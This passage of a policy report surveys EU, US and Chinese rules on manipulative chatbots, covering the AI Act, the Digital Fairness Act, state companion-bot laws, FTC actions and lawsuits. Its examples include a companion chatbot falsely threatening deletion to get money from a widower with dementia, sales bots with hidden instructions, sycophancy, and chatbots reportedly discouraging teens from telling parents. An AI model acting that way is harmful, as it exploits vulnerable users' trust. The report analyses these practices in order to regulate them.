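The outcome in both cases depends on the harm threshold. If the companion asked for €5, the first three elements would still be present, but Article 5 would almost certainly not apply. If the bookshop's chatbot used the same secret instructions to sell €15,000 loans to people who could not repay them, Article 5 very likely would apply. The ban also covers likely harm, so an authority could act before the widower had paid.

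Small losses are harder to judge when there are many of them. Harm can accumulate, so a plea for €5 every evening, which would cost the widower about €1,800 a year, might eventually qualify as significant harm. The Act also mentions harm to groups. If a million shoppers each overpaid by €3, they would lose €3 million together. A regulator could argue that this is significant harm to a group, but a court might well disagree.

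The widower's age and dementia would also bring the app under Article 5(1)(b). A lonely, healthy 35-year-old man with a steady job would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

If the bookshop or the app built its chatbot on another company's model, both companies have duties. According to the European Commission, a business that deploys a model must not use it for a banned practice or bypass its safeguards. The model's maker should build in safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse and prohibit banned uses in its terms. Releasing a model as free and open-source software doesn't exempt it from Article 5. This matters because, in the political persuasion experiments, a small open model became about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one.

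The Act exempts scientific research, including research into how people respond to deceptive AI. Companies may also experiment with manipulative techniques during early development, but the exemption for development doesn't cover testing under real-world conditions. An AI companion company that tested two kinds of goodbye on its customers to see which kept them longer could not use the development exemption as a defence.

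### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI. People must be told this no later than the first interaction, unless it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the Commission has published guidelines on these duties.

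This rule is useful for phone calls and lifelike avatars, where people may mistake an AI for a human. It will often add little for text chatbots, since nearly everyone in the disclosure experiment knew they were talking to an AI without being told. Users of a predatory chatbot don't know its influence objective, and Article 50 does not require companies to disclose it. The heating company could truthfully label its chatbot an AI assistant without disclosing that the chatbot has instructions to sell boilers.

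The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes the AI Act's obligations for chatbots and customer service assistants as minimal in most cases.

### Reading a user's emotions

The AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A school in the EU could not normally use an AI tutor that judged pupils' moods from their faces or voices. In other settings, emotion recognition is legal but counts as high-risk, which will bring duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. Companies that use it must also tell the people exposed to it.

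All these rules define emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The content of a typed message isn't biometric data. The rules would therefore restrict Rosenberg's coffeehouse glasses, but they wouldn't stop the boiler chatbot from inferring and exploiting a customer's fear when he writes that he is terrified of the cold.

### The Code of Practice for the largest models

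Makers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, have separate duties under the AI Act. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice they can follow to show they comply. Its safety chapter, which applies only to the most advanced models, lists four risks that companies must always assess: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

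The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. It emphasises multi-turn conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. Companies must evaluate their models for this risk, decide in advance how much of it they would accept, and report to the Commission's AI Office.

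OpenAI signed the Code a few months after removing persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. As a signatory, it still has to assess manipulation for models it offers in the EU. Google and Anthropic also signed, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the legal duties behind the Code still apply to it.

Like Google DeepMind's threshold, the Code is concerned with harm on a very large scale, so it would probably miss most predatory selling.

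### What changed in 2026, and what a company can pay

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, amended the EU's AI Act. It postponed the high-risk duties by 12 or 16 months, depending on the type of system, but did not reverse any rules that already applied. A guide to the changes, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, warns that it is misleading to say that the EU delayed the AI Act.

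They also added two bans to Article 5, on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on sexual images of people who have not consented. These took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people did not change.

| Rule | Start date | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation, exploiting vulnerabilities, and emotion recognition at work or in education | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
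| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | €15 million or 3% |
| Telling people about chatbots and emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk duties for permitted uses of emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |

The limit is normally the higher of the two amounts, but for small companies it is the lower. The high-risk category also includes AI intended to influence how people vote, so an openly political chatbot will face these duties from December 2027 even if it doesn't significantly harm anyone.

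### Italy's fine on the maker of Replika

The best-known European penalty against a companion chatbot was imposed under data protection law. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company that makes Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. It was concerned about children and emotionally fragile people, whose moods the app could affect. The regulator fined Luka €5 million in April 2025.

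The Garante found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for using people's data and had not adequately informed them about that use. Luka also had no age checks when the authority first intervened, although it claimed to exclude minors. The authority could fine Luka without proving that Replika had manipulated anyone or that a user had suffered significant harm. Outsiders can easily see that an age check is missing, whereas a manipulation case would require evidence about what Replika told people and how they reacted.

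### Consumer law and the sponsored book

Article 5 of the AI Act doesn't ban the bookshop chatbot, but the European Commission points out that other EU law still applies to AI systems the article doesn't ban. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids businesses from misleading consumers or hiding the commercial purpose of what they say. A practice can be unfair if it is likely to lead the average consumer to make a commercial decision they would not otherwise have made. The practice doesn't have to cause significant harm, so a bookshop that secretly steered customers towards sponsored titles would very likely break the law even if each book cost only $7.

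Enforcing this has been harder. A directive sets goals that each member state must meet through its own laws, so the EU has 27 national versions of these rules. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act*, proposed on 11 November 2026 as COM(2026) 1100, would keep their substance but move them into a regulation, which applies directly throughout the EU. It would also add rules for digital services.

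According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the more important reason for the change is enforcement. The Commission wants to investigate some of the most widespread infringements itself, and it can only enforce rules that apply directly. It could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For cases that national authorities coordinate across borders, each country would have to set a maximum fine of at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned.

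### Dark patterns and addictive design

The proposal would ban any business from using an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediaries, already contains a similar ban, but it applies only to platforms and excludes practices covered by consumer or data protection law. Before the proposal appeared, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argued that the Digital Services Act was too narrow and too weakly enforced to prevent harmful design.

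A blacklist would name practices that are always unfair. According to Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, it has 62 entries, ten of which are dark patterns. These include creating a false impression of scarcity and presenting refusal as the wrong choice. The list also includes repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, which resembles what some companion apps do when a user says goodbye. Lawmakers may have had buttons and pop-ups in mind, and courts would probably have to decide how far the ban on manipulative interfaces applies to what a chatbot writes. The Commission could add more dark patterns to the list later.

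The proposal would also clarify that continuing to use a service is a commercial decision. When a companion app manipulates a user who tries to say goodbye, the user usually loses time rather than money. Treating the decision to stay as legally comparable to a purchase would make this manipulation easier to challenge as an unfair practice.

Article 17 deals with features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for using an app every day, and certain interactions with AI. For adults, the main requirement is that companies let them switch these features off.

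Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), of the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that this leaves people to protect themselves against designs that companies deliberately test and profit from. The Commission considered having such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Yet in its own consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. Domínguez de Olazábal also worries that companies accused of manipulation could use the off switch as a defence.

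Some members of the European Parliament agree. Katarina Barley, a Social Democrat, wants the features off by default, and Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, expects the rule to become another annoying cookie banner (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital commissioner, replied that many adults like some of these features, such as streaks that reward them for exercising or practising a language, and that the off switch would have to be very visible.

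Virkkunen's defence works better for language apps than for AI companions. Someone practising Spanish can easily tell whether a streak is helping. Someone attached to a companion may not see the messages begging them to stay as a feature, and might feel cruel switching them off.

### Agents that take a commission

The proposal has rules for software agents that can conclude contracts for a consumer without human intervention. On first use, the consumer would choose whether to confirm every purchase, none, or only some, such as those above a certain price. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has any other conflict of interest with the merchant, Article 26 would require the agent to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever the consumer had chosen.

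In *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (Legal 500, 2026), the lawyers Barry Scannell and Laura Casey compare this to a duty of loyalty, an agent's obligation to put the client first. An agent funded by subscriptions could shop alone within its limits, while one funded by commissions would have to stop and ask. Unlike a label alone, this would give companies a reason to build agents without hidden sponsors.

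Article 26, however, would have done little for the shoppers in the sponsored-book experiment. That chatbot recommended books and left the choice to the shopper, and a similar chatbot that could not complete purchases would probably fall outside the article. Even if the article applied, confirmation would protect people only if they reconsidered their choice, and most shoppers in the experiment still chose a sponsored book when they had read a warning and could see the label. Article 26 also excludes financial services, so it would not apply to a chatbot that sells loans, even though bad advice about loans can do far more damage than bad advice about books.

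In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), the law professor Christoph Busch singles out the rules on shopping agents as particularly important because they should keep consumers in control of automated purchases. He is not entirely independent, since the Commission's impact assessment drew on his work.

### Personal data and vulnerable people

The proposal does little to stop a chatbot from using information about somebody to persuade them. It would ban profile-based adverts aimed at minors, personalised prices likely to harm minors or vulnerable people, and adverts based on sensitive data such as health, religion or political opinions. But a record of which arguments work on a particular customer need not contain any sensitive data. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that the option preferred in the impact assessment included a general ban on personalised adverts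 that exploit people's vulnerabilities, which is missing from the proposal's article on advertising.

The restrictions on prices and on adverts to minors also apply only if a business knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is vulnerable or a minor. The business wouldn't have to collect more data to find out.

Critics disagree about the proposal's new definition of vulnerability. It would include people whose judgement is impaired by a sufficiently grave misfortune or circumstance, as well as those vulnerable because of age, disability or credulity. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks the threshold is too high, because exhaustion, money worries or loneliness can change how people respond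 to pressure. The definition would still improve on Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act for users of companion apps, since severe loneliness might qualify.

The Digital Fairness Act is still a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, now have to negotiate the text. The act would apply 12 months after coming into force. According to a timeline cited in *Digitalregeln*, the whole act is expected to be binding by 2030 at the latest.

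### Chatbots and children

The Commission's proposed EU KIDS Act, presented on 17 September 2026, would set stricter rules to protect children, covering both companion and general-purpose chatbots. According to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026), the proposal includes safeguards against designs likely to make children emotionally dependent, limits on the use of data from earlier conversations, and compulsory child-safety tests. Some infringements could cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

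The limit on using earlier conversations would make it harder to build a persuasion profile of a child. Neither the AI Act nor the Digital Fairness Act addresses such profiling directly. The safety tests could also provide some of the missing evidence about teenagers if companies had to publish the results. Public consultation on the proposal closed on 3 December 2026, and Morrison Foerster does not expect the EU to adopt it before 2028.

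## What do the United States and China require of chatbots?

American rules on chatbots come mostly from the states, and they mainly protect children and people at risk of suicide. Adults have to rely on older consumer law if a chatbot secretly steers them towards a purchase, and they have almost no protection if it steers them towards a political view. China's internet regulator has drafted national rules that also deal with adults' emotional dependence on chatbots.

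### Twelve state laws

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares them. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. More may follow, since legislators in 37 states introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, 2026).

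Most of the twelve laws cover only chatbots that seem human and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation. Every state except Hawaii exempts chatbots that serve business purposes or some other narrow function.

All twelve laws require companies to tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI. All twelve also require a crisis protocol, under which the company must detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help. Oregon also expects companies to use clinical expertise in deciding what the chatbot does if the user stays suicidal after getting a helpline number.

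Limits on engagement tactics mostly protect minors. Typically, a company must take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from offering minors points for chatting longer or discouraging them from asking an adult for help. In most states, these duties apply only if the company knows or has reason to know that the user is a minor. Connecticut goes further and forbids a company to offer minors a chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions.

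### California's two laws

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in 2026. A California Legislature analysis, *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), describes the law's aim as addressing "the emotional manipulation risks posed by companion chatbots". But the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), contains no rule against manipulation.

California's SB 243 requires a notice that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. The company must have a suicide protocol and publish it. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual images. These rules don't prohibit a companion chatbot from pleading with an adult not to leave. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation,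 whichever is more.

California dealt with manipulation more directly in SB 1119 (Adam's Law), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. According to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies that admit children must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from discouraging breaks, simulating romantic interest or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. The chatbot must not ask for purchases as though the relationship depended on them. Parents control the default settings, which limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day.

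The law also bars companies from using personal information from a chat to target adverts at a child, though they may show labelled adverts that match an interest in a product expressed in the current session. Large companies will need independent audits from 2029. The full reports stay confidential, but companies must publish summaries.

SB 1119 also seems to leave a gap. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, and California laws normally take effect in the January after they pass, but most of the new duties start only on 1 July 2027. For the first half of 2027, companies would have to keep a suicide protocol but would not have to remind children to take breaks, at least under these two laws.

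### New York's ban on unsafe features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, developed it with the state attorney general's office and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" that companies may not provide to minors. Several concern influence, and the table compares these with California's newer law.

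| Subject | New York, under 18 | California's SB 1119, under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated emotion | No suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or feels human emotions | Reasonable measures against claims to be conscious, human or capable of emotion |
| Flattery | No flattery or sycophancy | Reasonable measures against excessive praise out of proportion to the context |
| Opinions and appeals | No output framed as the chatbot's personal opinion or an emotional appeal | No general rule |
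| Questions about feelings | No unprompted ones that go beyond a direct response to the user | No general rule |
| Confided information | No use of health or personal matters from an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago | Memory of past conversations off by default, with looser rules from age 16 |
| Secrecy | No encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help | Reasonable measures against telling a child to conceal use or not to raise health or safety concerns |
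| Highest civil penalty | $25,000 per violation | $5,000 per affected child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional |

New York's law covers not only companion chatbots but any generative AI that people can talk to in ordinary language and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, including ChatGPT. Companies may provide the restricted features only to users they have verified as adults, and a user's own claim isn't enough. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that everyone gets the child's version until they are verified.

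Of all the provisions in these laws, the rule on confided information comes closest to banning a persuasion profile. It would stop a chatbot from using a girl's account of a quarrel with her mother to make her feel that only the chatbot understands her. It may not cover a record showing that stories persuade her better than statistics. A court would have to decide whether that is a matter "personal to the user".

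It could also block helpful uses of memory. Brinsa repeats an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. The chatbot may be barred from using the earlier conversation to warn the child. California avoids this problem by excluding information needed for a child's safety from its definition of memory.

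Companies also can't easily tell what counts as flattery under New York's law. "I'm proud of you for telling me that" might be encouragement or a violation. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). A single bad reply might break the law, since the ban covers features that produce such output "at any point". California's "reasonable measures" standard gives more leeway to a company that has tried to prevent such replies.

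Even this broad list may not cover the most effective reply in the goodbye experiment, in which the companion hints that it has one more thing to say. The hint makes people curious without necessarily appealing to their emotions, and New York restricts output that optimises engagement only where it overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails. California's rule against discouraging breaks fits this reply better.

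### What remains open for adults

Neither state's newest law would do much to help the widower whose companion threatens to disappear unless he pays. California's rule on purchases that keep a relationship going is written for children. A company there can avoid checking ages by giving all its users, including him, the children's protections, but it doesn't have to.

Hidden selling is largely outside these laws too. SB 243 exempts a chatbot used only for customer service. New York exempts one that serves customers or strictly provides information about a business's products, as long as it can't discuss anything else. A bookshop could argue that its chatbot is exempt even when the shopper is 15. The attorney general could reply that a chatbot with secret instructions to promote certain titles does more than provide information. The exemption makes no difference for adult shoppers, because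 New York's restrictions no longer apply once the company has checked their age. None of the provisions described here requires a company to disclose what outcome it wants from a conversation.

Political persuasion is even less restricted. Adults have no protection equivalent to New York's ban on personal opinions, which would stop a chatbot from telling a 17-year-old "I support a basic income". The ban might not stop the chatbot from presenting one-sided facts about basic income, and supplying facts was the most persuasive strategy in the large British experiment.

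### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main national consumer protection agency, can act against chatbot companies without a new law because Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act already bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

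The bookshop's chatbot would probably be deceptive, since customers would take a paid promotion for neutral advice. The FTC has long objected to adverts disguised as something else, and it would not have to show that any customer suffered the significant harm that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act requires. But the bookshop could probably answer the charge by adding a clear label, which would leave most of the chatbot's influence in place.

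The ban on unfair practices could cover tactics that involve no false statement, such as a companion chatbot's guilt trip, but the difficulty would be showing a substantial injury. The FTC accepts that small losses suffered by enough people can add up to one, but it has more experience measuring lost money than lost time. The false threat to delete the widower's companion would be a simpler case, because it is a lie told to get money.

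The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 unless the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order. Because Section 5 concerns commerce, it gives little protection against a campaign that uses a chatbot to win votes.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots and how they make money from engagement. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC uses such orders to study an industry and can issue them without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) describes FTC and congressional investigations as part of the growing scrutiny that shaped that year's bills.

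A newer investigation is closer to enforcement. In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly asked about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Those questions could cover manipulation but do not focus on it.

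### What the lawsuits test

The best-known case against a companion company tested whether a chatbot can be a defective product. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She argued that the app's design made children dependent on it. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

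In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no jury decided whether the design caused the death. No appeals court reviewed the ruling either.

Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots aren't liable when somebody uses factual information to commit a crime. Adam Raine's parents have also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide. These cases are about physical harm, but a ruling that a chatbot's conversational design can be defective would also help people who lost money to a manipulative chatbot.

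Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer protection law on 1 June 2026. Rohrer (2026) reports in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* that a separate investigation Uthmeier had already opened also covers possible criminal charges. A federal judge later returned the lawsuit to state court, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

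In September, Uthmeier asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing new models without third-party guardrails (Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). The second request goes far beyond what consumer cases usually seek. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (Calvert, 2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, Clay Calvert expects other plaintiffs to use the suit as a template whether or not Florida wins.

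Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable so that people would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

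This theory resembles the worry that attachment makes people less likely to check what a chatbot tells them, and courts could accept it without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product. But the states would still have to prove that OpenAI misrepresented something or that the design was unfair, and the experiments on friendly chatbots give them only mixed support.

OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and works with outside experts. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and many of the alleged incidents may therefore predate its current safeguards. Common Sense Media says that some of these safeguards don't work as intended.

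### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

The First Amendment stops American governments from restricting speech without strong reasons, and judges are especially suspicious of laws that target its content. If a chatbot's replies are speech, judges would examine New York's bans on flattery and personal opinions very closely. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says the law's vague wording raises First Amendment concerns and that companies might have to restrict tutoring and homework tools.

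In *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026), Corbin Barthold of the think tank TechFreedom argues that AI output is speech rather than conduct, and that protecting it is better than letting the government decide what answers an AI may give. His argument relies on people's right to receive information, so it does not require computers to have rights. By this reasoning, a law against chatbots that criticise the government would injure readers even if no human wrote the criticism.

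Judge Conway's ruling in the Garcia case is the best-known decision on whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, and it left the question open. She accepted that Character Technologies could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared" at that early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She did not rule that the output was unprotected, and other courts don't have to follow her decision.

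The same argument has since come up in the shooting cases. The widow of one victim told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Cases on social media offer some guidance. In August 2026, a federal judge refused to block a California law against showing children personalised feeds without their parents' consent. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he regarded such feeds as a "mirror" of users' own interests and not as the platforms' speech. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* also reports a repeated refusal to block the law.

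A state could use this reasoning to defend a limit on how a chatbot selects tactics from a user's past reactions. The reasoning fits restrictions on the replies themselves less well, because a chatbot writes new sentences, which look much more like expression than a feed's sorting of existing posts does.

Rules that require companies to say something can also violate the First Amendment. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued New York in November 2026 over mental health warnings on social media. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, accuses the state of turning websites into its mouthpieces. A court had already blocked a similar measure in Colorado, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*.

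The outcome matters less for a notice that a chatbot is an AI, because the Supreme Court has long let governments require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell. California's SB 243 also requires companies to state that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, which is closer to the contested warnings because it is partly a judgement about risk.

States can most easily defend rules against commercial deception. The Supreme Court held in *Central Hudson* (1980) that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so the heating company has no constitutional right to present its sales chatbot as an independent adviser. Rules on design, such as a time limit or a working exit button, are also easier to defend than rules on content, because they apply whatever the chatbot is talking about.

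Political persuasion is at the other extreme. A law against chatbots that argue for a basic income would almost certainly fail in court. Requiring them to disclose who is paying for the argument would have a better chance, since the Supreme Court has upheld disclosure rules for political adverts while striking down limits on political spending.

### Industry drafts and federal bills

Technology companies were also trying to write state safety rules that would exempt some of their key products, NPR reported in September in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026). One obvious way to do this is to define the covered chatbots narrowly. A bill limited to chatbots that sustain a relationship may leave out a general assistant, even if a teenager confides in it every night.

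Businesses also have legitimate reasons to want narrow definitions. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected that an earlier draft of New York's bill covered reading aids, coding assistants and customer service bots, even though they posed none of the dangers the bill was meant to address. The final law exempts some of these, but only if they can't talk about other subjects, and a coding assistant built on a general model usually can.

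Congress has done little to regulate AI, as Levy notes, but members have proposed national rules for chatbots. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify every user's age. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced a month earlier, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over defective ones in federal court. That would remove one of OpenAI's main defences. As introduced, neither bill would require a chatbot to disclose its influence objective to an adult.

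Some politicians want to override state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on these laws from a budget bill. In an executive order that December, President Donald Trump told the Justice Department to challenge them in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. Trump also asked for a bill that would override state AI laws but spare those protecting children. If Congress followed that plan, the few protections that adults have would be most at risk.

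### China's draft rules on human-like AI

China already has binding rules related to manipulation. Its 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms forbid companies to use algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to guard against minors becoming overly dependent on their services.

On 27 December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft *Interim Measures for the Administration of Human-like Interactive AI Services* and invited comments until 25 January 2026. This section describes that draft, and later versions may have changed its provisions. The draft covers services that imitate human personality, thinking and communication style to interact emotionally with the public. That plainly includes companion apps, but probably not a chatbot that only quotes boiler prices.

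China's draft prohibits emotional manipulation that damages users' dignity or mental health. It also bars providers from using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions. Unlike Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, this second ban does not separately require significant harm. If the widower's companion used a false threat to get €5 out of him, it could break the Chinese rule but almost certainly not the European one. This breadth makes the Chinese rule vague, because officials would decide which decisions are unreasonable.

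Providers may not design their services to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or induce dependence. When a user asks to leave, by pressing a button or typing certain words, the service must stop promptly. This would rule out manipulative replies to a goodbye, for adults as well as children. After two hours of continuous use, a pop-up would suggest a break.

Children would need a guardian's consent to use emotional companions. Services would not be allowed to imitate an elderly user's relatives. Providers would need separate consent before training models on users' conversations. Services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users would have to undergo a security assessment.

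American states mostly prohibit particular features and leave the rest to lawsuits, whereas the Chinese draft makes providers responsible for users' emotional condition. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and dependence, and intervene when either became extreme. If a user explicitly threatened suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation.

Such monitoring could help a lonely person whom nobody else is watching. It would also require every companion company to build the sensor in Rosenberg's feedback loop. A company that can tell when a user is becoming dependent can use the same measurement to decide when to ask for money, so protecting users depends on enforcing the ban on manipulation.

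China's draft also prohibits output that endangers national security and expects training data to reflect "core socialist values". The rules would protect users' epistemic agency from companies, but they would also help the state decide which opinions users hear.

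## Which further protections are proposed, and would they work?

Existing law does little about chatbots secretly steering adults until somebody notices. Several researchers and campaigners therefore want rules that apply earlier, covering the data a chatbot uses, how it chooses its replies, or the payments behind them.

### A ban on persuasive feedback loops

In 2023, Rosenberg recommended that regulators ban platforms from "closing the loop" around people for persuasive purposes. Under this ban, a company could still try to persuade a user, but it could not use the user's reactions to decide what to try next.

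Read literally, the ban would outlaw ordinary conversation. If a customer writes that a new boiler is too expensive, a chatbot that suggests monthly instalments is already using his reaction. A chatbot that had to ignore what customers said would be useless to honest companies too.

A narrower ban could cover systems built to choose replies by their expected effect on a person's beliefs or purchases, like the reward model in the British political experiments. Such a system requires records of how earlier conversations changed people, a model trained on those records and code that applies the model. Inspectors could look for all three. They would find nothing similar at a company that only instructs a language model to sell, because that model adapts to customers by reading their messages.

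The narrower ban would probably not prevent most persuasion, because the reward model added little to models that companies had already post-trained heavily, and the bookshop chatbot needed only sales instructions to persuade.

A ban limited to real-time loops would also miss slower ones. A companion app that tests different goodbye messages on its users is optimising its influence without tracking any one person's reactions from moment to moment, so a ban would also have to cover such tests. The Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, describes generative AI in advertising as allowing "continuous optimization of persuasion itself".

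Rosenberg worries more about propaganda than about sales. He writes that using AI to upsell customers "is not a societal threat", but that the same tactics could spread disinformation at scale. In the United States, however, his ban would be harder to defend in politics than in commerce.

### Telling a tutor from a salesman

A good tutor also watches for confusion, changes tactics and tries again. Rosenberg wants strict regulation of agents that copy a person's speech rhythm, gestures or breathing to build rapport, but he grants that the same mirroring could help a tutor or a personal assistant. A ban therefore has to distinguish good purposes from bad ones, and companies can easily claim a good purpose.

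Companies would find it harder to misdescribe the metric a system is built to raise. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) distinguishes signals that track users' benefit from measures of their satisfaction and measures of engagement tied to retention or revenue. Optimising for benefit creates no conflict of interest. Satisfaction is an imperfect substitute for benefit, so relying on it initially raises a question of competence. Optimising for engagement tied to revenue creates a real conflict, because the company is judging what is good for users by a measure of what is good for itself.

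Suppose a company uses a feedback loop to adjust its Spanish tutor. The loop serves learners if its target is how much they can say unaided a month later, but it may serve only the company if the target is minutes spent in the app, even if the company advertises only fluency. Engineers have to specify the target somewhere, so an inspector can ask to see it.

Some cases will remain mixed, since people who learn well also renew their subscriptions. Lange argues that using a satisfaction measure becomes disloyal when a company knows the measure is misleading but leaves it unchanged because fixing it would reduce engagement. A regulator would need internal test results and probably emails to prove this, so it could do so for a few large companies but not for every shop with a chatbot.

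### Emotions, memory and borrowed faces

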